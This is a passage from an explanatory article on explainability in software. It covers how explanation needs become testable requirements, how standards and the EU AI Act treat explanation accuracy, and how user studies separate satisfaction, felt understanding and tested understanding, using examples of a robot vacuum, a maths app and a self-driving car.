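The most common sign was navigating back and forth, for instance when searching the settings. Usage data from the vacuum cleaner's app might therefore show where owners get lost. But owners who wonder whether the robot sends pictures of their bedroom to the manufacturer may not do anything unusual in the app. The data would probably not reveal that concern, so teams still have to ask about privacy.

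The study can't show how often these signs would raise a false alarm, because participants described only moments when they had needed an explanation. For example, people also go back and forth between two settings they understand in order to compare them. Deters and colleagues say the signs still need testing in practice, and suggest recording them while people use a prototype and then interviewing those people.

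The choice of method also affects the results. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) summarises an industrial case study in which interviews yielded the most distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys collected the most needs overall but with more repetition. Participants also named more needs, and more varied ones, when they first answered freely and then saw a list of categories.

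### From a need to a requirement

In *Explainable software systems*, Chazette and colleagues describe how to turn a need such as "I don't know why the car is taking this route" into requirements, using a self-driving car as their example. The team first sets its objectives, here that passengers understand the choice of route and have a better experience. It then identifies constraints. Passengers have time to read before the journey, but during it they may have to decide quickly. Next, the team defines what Chazette and colleagues call the explainability vision, which covers the type of explanation and the aspects to explain. For the car, they choose causal explanations of the route, based on arrival time and traffic. The team derives the requirements from the objectives, constraints and vision, and designers then choose the form of the explanation, for instance an icon with a short spoken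 message.

Chazette and colleagues also separate two levels of evaluation. A team assesses the explanations themselves at the explanation level, and their effects on other qualities of the product, such as usability, at the system level.

A requirement can succeed on one level and fail on the other. In *Requirements on Explanations*, Chazette, Klös and colleagues present a framework that links a project's circumstances to the characteristics of its explanations and to methods for evaluating them. They used it to add explanations to an existing navigation system, and report that people then used the system more often, accepted it more readily and were more satisfied. These results are good evidence that the framework is useful to a company, but they do not show that the explanations were correct.

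The team must also decide whether an explanation inside the product is the best response. *From Quality Properties to Practice* gives three options: reply to the user directly, explain within the app, or change the system so that the question no longer arises. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025) defines a navigation app's explainability in terms of its support team, which must be able to help users with an article or a reply in the app store, so an app can meet this definition without being self-explainable.

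### Ten properties of a well-written requirement

Obaidi and colleagues studied how to word such a decision. They screened 70 papers, drew on eight of them, including an international standard for requirements engineering, and interviewed three developers about faults in real requirements. This gave them 24 properties of a good requirement, from which they removed three that were hard to separate from the others or had little to do with wording. Twenty practitioners then rated the remaining 21 for usefulness and chose the five most and five least important.

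The final guideline contains ten properties. A requirement should be unambiguous, clear, understandable, verifiable, readable, well structured, objective and complete. It should also define its terms and describe only one thing. Each property comes with an instruction. For verifiability, the writer must include measurable criteria and avoid terms like "user-friendly". For completeness, the writer must name the actor, trigger, system behaviour and expected outcome.

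The ten properties do not include correctness, although practitioners rated it among the most useful and often put it in their top five. Correctness here means that the requirement matches what stakeholders need, not that the explanation is true. Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can judge it from the requirement's text alone. For example, a requirement that specifies precisely how the vacuum cleaner must explain its cleaning pattern could have all ten properties even if owners only ever ask about skipped rooms.

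Obaidi and colleagues built the guideline into a tool based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The tool drafts a requirement from a user's complaint, scores it on each property and suggests improvements. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. Obaidi and colleagues call all six requirements engineers, but only three had that job. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Some of this gain may come from practice, because everyone wrote by hand first.

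Eighteen developers then compared the 18 pairs of requirements without finding a clear difference in quality. They rated how well the wording would help them implement the requirement on a scale from −3 to +3, and the median was 1.5 for the handwritten versions and 2 for the tool's. On the same scale, the median for quality of wording was 1 for both. When asked which version would be easier to implement, they chose the handwritten one 107 times and the tool's 124 times, and had no preference 93 times. With so few participants, these results do not establish that the two are equally good.

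The experiment also provides little evidence about the guideline itself, because participants had it in front of them when they wrote by hand. Testing the guideline would require comparing requirements written with and without it. A stronger language model might produce better drafts today, but a vague complaint would still leave the user's meaning unclear.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

One of the tool's drafts followed a template but was still untestable. It required explanations in a mathematics app to make the interface "easier to understand", and its suggestions were tooltips, an introduction for new users, clear error messages and reasons for permissions. Developers rated it lowest of all the tool's drafts for ease of implementation. Obaidi and colleagues point out that the draft does not specify which parts of the interface are difficult, when explanations should appear or how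 to verify the result.

No rewording can supply this information, so the team has to go back to the users. Suppose it finds that pupils aged 11 to 13 enter 2/4, see only the word "Wrong", and do not realise that the app wanted the fraction in its lowest terms. The team could first consider changing the app to accept 2/4. If the teachers insist on lowest terms, it could replace the draft with four requirements:

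| Aspect | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Production and timing | When the app rejects an answer that has the right value but the wrong form, it must display a message about the form within one second. | Submit such answers automatically and measure the delay. |
| Correctness | The message must list exactly those rules of form that the answer breaks. | Prove this from the marking program, or compare the message with the program's result for every combination of rules. |
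| Understanding | After reading the message, at least 80% of pupils aged 11 to 13 must correct the answer at the first attempt. This applies separately to native speakers of the app's language and to other pupils. | Test both groups with answers they have not seen before. |
| Improvement | The share of pupils who correct the answer must be at least 20 percentage points higher than among pupils who see only "Wrong". | Assign pupils to the two versions at random and compare the results. |

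The figures are examples, and a real team would agree on them with teachers. Developers can check the first two requirements before any pupil sees the app. The third is necessary because a good average can hide a group of pupils who are struggling. The fourth is necessary because many pupils might work out the mistake without help. If 78% of them correct their answers after seeing only "Wrong", a message that raises this to 82% meets the third requirement but helps very little.

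Together, the last three requirements let a team test whether an explanation meets Schwammberger's definition of goodness. Meeting them does not show that pupils needed this message more than another, so for that the team has to rely on what it learned from the pupils and their teachers.

### Official criteria

Standards bodies and lawmakers have their own criteria for explanations. Four documents are particularly relevant, and they differ most in whether they require explanations to be accurate.

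The IEEE standard 7001-2021 covers the transparency of autonomous systems. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and experts who advise in legal disputes. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. At higher levels, users can ask the system why it has just done something or what it would do in a given situation, and at the top level its explanations adapt to the user. A tester can check whether these functions exist. The standard defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour. This comes close to requiring correctness, but an honest developer can still give a wrong reason by mistake, and the definition does not require proof that an explanation is correct.

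The US standards agency NIST is more explicit. In its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues propose that a system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes
- make its explanations understandable to individual users
- correctly reflect, in its explanations, the process that generated the output
- operate only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output

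The third principle, "explanation accuracy", applies to the explanation, not the output. If the mathematics app wrongly rejects 1/2 because of a programming error, an accurate explanation would reveal the faulty rule. Together, the second and third principles resemble Schwammberger's goodness, except that they do not require a proof or a measured gain in understanding.

In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification that describes methods for explaining AI systems to different stakeholders. The March draft defines an explanation as a rationale or a justification, expressed in a way that people can understand (ISO/IEC, 2025). A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the decision. A *justification* only has to give sufficient grounds for the decision, whether or not the system used them. A bank could therefore justify rejecting a loan by citing the applicant's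 low income, even if its program never considered income. This would count as an explanation under the draft's definition but would fail NIST's third principle.

The draft also defines *behavioural accuracy* as how well the system's actual decisions match the outcomes that an explanation leads to. This is a form of fidelity, so an explanation can score well on it and still name the wrong cause.

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the four that is law. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. People can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the role the AI system played. Hiring is among the high-risk uses, so this right could help the rejected applicant for the IT job. The Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk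 systems, but none specifically for explanations. A court would presumably not accept an invented reason as meaningful, but the Act provides no test for detecting one. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues, who found the Act's rules on explainability so abstract that it is difficult to derive specific metrics from them.

| Document | What it asks for | Accuracy of the explanation | Status |
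|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | levels of transparency for five groups | information must be honest and relevant to causes | voluntary standard, published in 2022 |
| NIST's four principles | reasons, understandable explanations, explanation accuracy, knowledge of limits | an explicit principle | non-binding report from September 2021 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | guidance on choosing and applying explanation methods | the draft defines behavioural accuracy but also allows justifications that were not the cause | first edition published in September 2025 |
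| EU AI Act | interpretable output for users of high-risk systems, and explanations for people affected by certain decisions | no separate requirement | in force since August 2024, with obligations that start in stages |

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

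None of the provisions described here sets a pass mark for understanding, such as the 80% in the mathematics app example. A school that wants one has to write it into its contract with the supplier.

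## Testing explanations with people

A school that wants such a pass mark must first decide what to measure. It could ask pupils whether the app's messages were clear or check whether they correct the next fraction, and the results may differ. The vacuum cleaner's manufacturer has the same choice. Suppose its robot brakes hard only when something is in its way and a sensor is obscured, and its app gives both reasons. The manufacturer could measure any of the following:

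| Measure | What researchers ask or observe | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with the explanation?" | owners like the message | the message may be empty or false |
| Felt understanding | "How well do you understand why the robot braked?" | owners believe they understand | they may be mistaken |
| Tested understanding | "A chair is in the way and the sensors are clean. Will the robot brake hard?" | owners can work out what the robot does | they may not use this knowledge at home |
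| Task performance | whether owners get the robot moving again, and how quickly | owners reach their goal | they may succeed by luck |
| Trust that matches reliability | whether owners follow the app when it is right and not when it is wrong | owners rely on the app as much as it deserves | their reasons for doing so |

Researchers can test people's understanding with two kinds of question. Prediction questions are about what the robot will do in a new situation. In a what-if question, one detail of a past event is changed, and people judge what would have happened, for instance whether the robot would still have braked if its sensor had been clean. Researchers can find the correct answers to both kinds from the verified model or by running the robot.

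Task performance includes how long people take. *Evaluating Explainability* cites an experiment in which people took 140% longer to process a detailed explanation graph and answer questions about it than with heat maps. When the designers made the graph interactive, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%.

Researchers need to measure both how much people say they trust a system and how often they rely on it, because people don't always act on their opinions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. Judging by a questionnaire alone, its errors would have seemed unlikely to do them much harm. A high trust rating isn't necessarily good either, because people can trust a system too much. Participants in *Assessing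 the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) trusted a program with explanations slightly more than their own manual scoring (8.8 against 8.4 on average), but one of them performed poorly with the program and, judging by a written comment, trusted it too much.

In *A Means to what End?*, Deters, Droste and Schneider argue that explainability serves other goals, such as transparency and user satisfaction, so how to evaluate it depends on the goal. In 2024, Deters's group published a quality model of aspects, criteria and metrics from the literature. *Literature references for the Explainability Quality Model* (2024) lists the papers behind each one. For the vacuum cleaner, the aspect could be understanding, the criterion that owners can predict when the robot will brake, and the metric the share of prediction questions they answer correctly. A company that mainly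 wants fewer support calls would count the calls instead.

This flexibility is useful in product development, but a company could choose satisfaction as its goal, and a pleasant but false message might then score well. Schwammberger's definition of goodness is less flexible because it requires a measured gain in understanding.

### Felt and tested understanding

People can easily come to feel that they understand a system. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed non-technical users a table of loan applications with a program's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. Colours based on Shapley values showed how much each detail, such as the number of dependants, raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at four points: after exploring the table, after describing in writing how the program worked,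 after answering eight questions about its predictions, and after seeing how many they had got right. A moderator supervised 40 participants by video, and another 107 took part online on their own.

| | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before any explanation | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
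| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of 8 (guessing gives 1.86) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Between their first look at the explanations and the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online participants lowered their rating. By the end, the online group felt they understood the program less than before seeing any explanation.

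Seeing their results reduced people's confidence, but answering the questions alone did not. So researchers who ask for ratings after a test will probably still get inflated ones if they don't tell participants how they did. Writing a description lowered the ratings significantly only in the supervised group, whose members spent longer on it.

People in the experiment overrated their understanding, but it did not measure how much the explanations taught them. Everyone answered the questions after seeing the explanations, so there is no baseline score for comparison. They did better than chance, so they had probably either learned something about the program or guessed sensibly from what they knew about loans.

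Even a correct explanation can make people overconfident. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites research in which scientifically accurate videos led learners to overestimate how much they had understood, and suggests adding learning tasks to help them notice the gaps.

People's sense that they understand a system can still be informative. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people's ratings of how predictable a system seemed were related to how well they actually predicted it. But participants who trusted the system more made worse predictions, so a company that used trust as a sign of understanding would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

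Researchers still use participants' ratings as their only measure. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested texts that a language model wrote to accompany visual explanations. The texts raised perceived understanding and perceived trust, and the increase in perceived understanding partly accounted for the increase in perceived trust. An explanation that only made people overconfident could produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that anyone understood the system better.

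### Explanations without content

Medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo because patients may feel better just from taking a pill. Explanations can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for fictional people to start drawing their Social Security pensions. Participants, in three groups of 63, practised on ten cases, and after each one a program showed them the best age. The first group received no further information. The second also received a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds nothing, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The third received a useful reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments.

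All three groups then worked on ten new cases without help. Their choices were wrong by the following number of years on average:

| Message during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

The group with useful messages did significantly better than the group with empty ones. Its advantage over the group with no messages was not quite statistically significant, but it earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. The type of message accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors (η² = .06), so individual differences mattered much more.

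Both groups that received messages were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. This is weaker evidence against satisfaction ratings than it may seem, because two of the three statements behind the score are about whether participants enjoyed the program or working with it. Participants rated the useful explanations slightly higher than the empty ones for helping them understand. The difference was not significant, but Shymanski and colleagues could not show that the ratings were equal either. Better-worded questions might therefore distinguish empty explanations from useful ones, at least roughly.

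Success in the task also affected the ratings. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and found the explanations more helpful. Similarly, if the vacuum cleaner starts moving again by itself, its owner may credit the app's message even though it didn't cause the restart.

Shymanski and colleagues cite two other placebo studies with conflicting results. Eiband's group found that empty explanations raised trust in a food recommendation system as much as real ones did. Nourani's group found that participants in an image classification task responded differently to meaningful and meaningless heat maps.

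The empty messages about pensions were true. An engineer who checked only correctness would have had no reason to reject them.

### Explanations that are wrong

People can be good at noticing false explanations when they can see what happened. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short simulated drives in a self-driving car. Each participant saw nine situations in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation. In one situation, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". Another version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third gave a wrong reason and also the wrong action, merging right. The analysis covers 24 situations in which the car drove correctly.

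| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Satisfaction was a good indicator of correctness here. The wrong reason alone caused most of the fall in satisfaction, even though the car was right to brake in either case. Wrong actions that would have led to an accident if the car had carried them out lowered satisfaction by about half a point more than harmless ones.

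Confidence in the driving also fell, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving never changed. The passengers' reaction seems reasonable, though, because a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misidentified the pedestrian, and a mistake like that could affect its driving next time. The mistake could also have arisen only when a program put a correct internal explanation into words, and the passengers had no way to tell which had happened. In that case, they lost confidence in a car that had recognised everything correctly.

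Errors were easy to spot in the experiment because the road was in full view, most people know what a cyclist looks like, and every participant saw both the accurate and the wrong versions of each situation. A passenger who looks up from a phone after the car has braked might well believe an explanation that wrongly mentions a cyclist. The participants were young (23.6 years on average), and many were students.

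In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts saw explanations of a program for bail decisions and said whether they trusted it. Misleading explanations led them to trust a program that they otherwise considered untrustworthy. Their answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and they could not inspect the program to check whether it used them.

People don't always recognise a faulty explanation, even when they can see the evidence. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants estimated people's ages from photographs with the help of a model, which highlighted parts of each picture. Sound explanations scored 5.37 out of 7 and random ones 4.71. Most participants called the highlighted areas reasonable even when these obviously missed the face, and the faulty explanations did not significantly reduce their trust in the model's predictions.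 One possible reason is that a coloured patch next to a face has no definite meaning, so it is harder to reject than a statement such as "A cyclist is crossing the road", which is plainly false if there is no cyclist.

People also judge a system by its results. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers of different accuracy and found that users did not trust a very inaccurate one, whatever explanation came with it. A false explanation is therefore more dangerous in a system that usually works, because the system's results give users no reason to doubt it.

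The models in these older experiments are out of date, but the experiments tested human judgement, which has probably changed less. A newer experiment, *When AI Persuades* (2026), found that users trusted deliberately persuasive explanations of wrong answers almost as much as honest explanations. Some users resisted the persuasive explanations because they knew the subject, but only a minority relied on their own knowledge.

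Wrong explanations can also make people worse at their work. *Evaluating Explainability* cites a study in which people reading medical images performed worse when a computer's marks were intentionally misplaced, and others in which biased explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. One proposed remedy is to match explanations to the system's confidence. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend this, according to *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025). For example, a car with low confidence in what it has detected could announce "Braking, something is crossing the road". This would help only with errors for which the system's confidence is reduced.

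Low satisfaction is a useful warning, especially when people can compare an explanation with what they see, but high satisfaction is not evidence that the explanation is correct. The owner of the vacuum cleaner can see a chair in the hallway, but not whether the robot would have braked for it with clean sensors. The owner's rating can't settle that question, so the manufacturer has to check it against the robot or its model.

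### A guideline for wording

Many explanations reach users as replies from a support team. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) developed a guideline for writing such explanations. They screened 100 publications and used 11, then interviewed three users about what makes a good explanation. This gave them 43 features, such as a polite style or frequent paragraphs, and 17 people rated the usefulness of these features on a scale from −3 to +3. The guideline recommends the 22 features with a median rating of at least 2. It advises against the four with a median of −2 or lower: humour, a romantic style, emojis and irrelevant advertising.

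According to the guideline, an explanation should address the user's question, be short and concrete, match the reader's knowledge, and proceed in logical steps. It should also use a neutral style and frequent paragraph breaks, and name a person or team to contact. Greetings and contact details suit a personal reply better than a message inside an app.

The guideline also sets a target of 40 to 49 for the Flesch score, which rates how easy a text is to read. Obaidi and colleagues describe this as roughly the level of a newspaper. The English version of the formula is

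206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

and a higher score means an easier text. Consider the sentence "The robot braked because two things were true at the same time: something was in its way and a sensor was obscured." It has 22 words and 27 syllables, so it scores about 81. To reach the target, a writer would have to make it harder to read. On the English scale, scores from 30 to 50 usually count as difficult. The target reflects what 17 people, most of whom rated their software knowledge as good or very good, said they preferred. Nobody tested whether they understood such texts better. Replacing "and" with "or" would make the sentence false without changing its score at all.

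Obaidi and colleagues built the guideline into a writing tool much like their tool for requirements. Six practitioners from one company each wrote three explanations by hand and three with the tool. The average time was 342 seconds by hand and 259 seconds with the tool, which is 24% less, but with so few texts this difference was not statistically significant.

A different group of 17 people then compared 12 pairs of explanations, each with one handwritten version and one from the tool. In 204 comparisons, they preferred the tool's version 117 times and the handwritten one 54 times, and rated the two equally 33 times. Median satisfaction was 2 for the tool's versions and 1 for the handwritten ones, on the scale from −3 to +3. The 204 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only 17 people and 12 pairs, but the preference was fairly consistent. Fourteen of the 17 people chose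 the tool's version more often than the handwritten one, and it was chosen more often in 9 of the 12 pairs.

All the writers received the content of the explanations as bullet points, which was a sensible way to isolate the effect of wording. The experiment shows that wording alone can change how satisfied people are. It provides no evidence about correctness, because the content was supplied, or about understanding, because participants rated the texts without having to use them.

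Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge that fluent, professional phrasing may have influenced the ratings. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues, which found that many of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from the website Stack Overflow contained incorrect information, yet users sometimes preferred them because they were well written. That study tested an older model, and current ones make fewer such mistakes. But if a support team gives the writing tool a false bullet point, better wording may only make it more convincing.

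### How often researchers test with users

Researchers seldom test explanations with people. A 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues covered more than 300 papers that introduced methods for explaining machine-learning models. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few selected examples. User testing is probably no more common for explanations derived from system models, since several of those methods have not been implemented and nobody could have tested them.

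Even when researchers involve users, they often ask only for opinions. Shymanski and colleagues cite a review in which van der Waa's group found that many studies relied heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence.

*A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. In *application-grounded* tests, researchers observe experts doing their real work, which is slow and expensive but shows the actual effect of an explanation. *Human-grounded* tests use less specialised participants, so they cost less but reveal little about specialised settings. *Functionally grounded* tests involve no people and are probably the cheapest.

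Automated tests can be a poor substitute for testing with people. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (2024) lists BLEU and ROUGE among the commonly used metrics. Both measure how many words or phrases a text shares with a reference text. If "or" replaced "and" in the vacuum cleaner's message, the message would still share 21 of its 22 words with the reference.

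Researchers also find it hard to compare results. In a talk recorded in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a Dagstuhl seminar, Simone Stumpf observed that researchers describe technical measures in different terms and apply them in different ways. Stumpf also recalled that the original aim of XAI was to increase understanding among users without AI expertise and lead them to appropriate trust.

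### A test for the vacuum cleaner

A sound test of whether an explanation is good need not be very expensive. The manufacturer could first verify the message about the obstacle and the sensor, then show owners a video of the robot braking and randomly assign each owner one of four messages.

| Group | Message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "The robot braked." | shows what owners can work out for themselves |
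| Empty | "The robot braked because its program told it to stop." | shows the effect of receiving any reason at all |
| Correct | "The robot braked because two things were true at the same time: something was in its way and a sensor was obscured." | the explanation under test |
| False | "The robot brakes if something is in its way or a sensor is obscured." | shows whether the questions can expose a false message |

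*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) recommends including a group without explanations when researchers do not yet know whether explanations make a difference. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) showed that expectations alone can change how people perceive a system, so researchers need to show participants an empty message in place of an explanation.

All owners then answer eight yes-or-no questions about whether the robot will brake hard in a new situation. In four of these situations, something is in the way and a sensor is obscured. In two, there is only an obstacle, and in the other two only an obscured sensor. The right answer is "yes" four times and "no" four times, so owners who always give the same answer get only half of them right. The score also indicates how owners have understood the message:

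| What the owner believes | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both conditions are necessary | 8 |
| Only the obstacle matters | 6 |
| Either condition is enough | 4 |

If most owners in the third group believe that either condition is enough, the manufacturer has to reword a message that it has already proved correct. Answers to the individual questions can distinguish these owners from those who are guessing, because owners who hold this belief answer "yes" every time.

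The manufacturer can also ask owners how satisfied they are and how well they feel they understand the robot's behaviour, but it should report these ratings separately and not let them offset a low score. To measure task performance, it could give some owners a robot with a dirty sensor and a chair in front of it, and time how long they take to get it moving. To test trust, the app could occasionally display a wrong reason, such as an obscured sensor when all the sensors are clean. Owners whose trust matches the app's reliability would check the sensor before acting on the message. The researchers would have to tell the owners about the deception afterwards.

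The pension experiment offers a starting point for the sample size. Its published averages and test statistic imply that individual errors had a standard deviation of about 0.88 years. The useful messages reduced the average error by 0.53 years compared with the empty ones, which is 0.6 standard deviations, and by 0.35 years compared with no messages, which is 0.4. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

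people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The first comparison needs about 45 people per group and the second about 100. Shymanski and colleagues had 63, which may be why only the first was clearly significant for test errors.

The manufacturer should therefore plan for about 100 owners per group, or 400 in total. To make a claim about a particular target group as well, such as owners over 70, it needs about 400 of them too. A message about braking may have a smaller effect than a lesson about pensions, and half the effect would require four times as many people. A pilot study would give a better estimate of the effect. The manufacturer should also decide in advance the smallest gain that would matter, for instance one more correct answer out of eight.

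The manufacturer can check the test itself by looking at the scores of owners who read the false message. Owners who believe that message should answer "yes" to all eight questions and get four right. If owners who read the false message score as well as those who read the correct one, the questions do not distinguish between the two messages, and the manufacturer needs better questions before it can call its explanation good.
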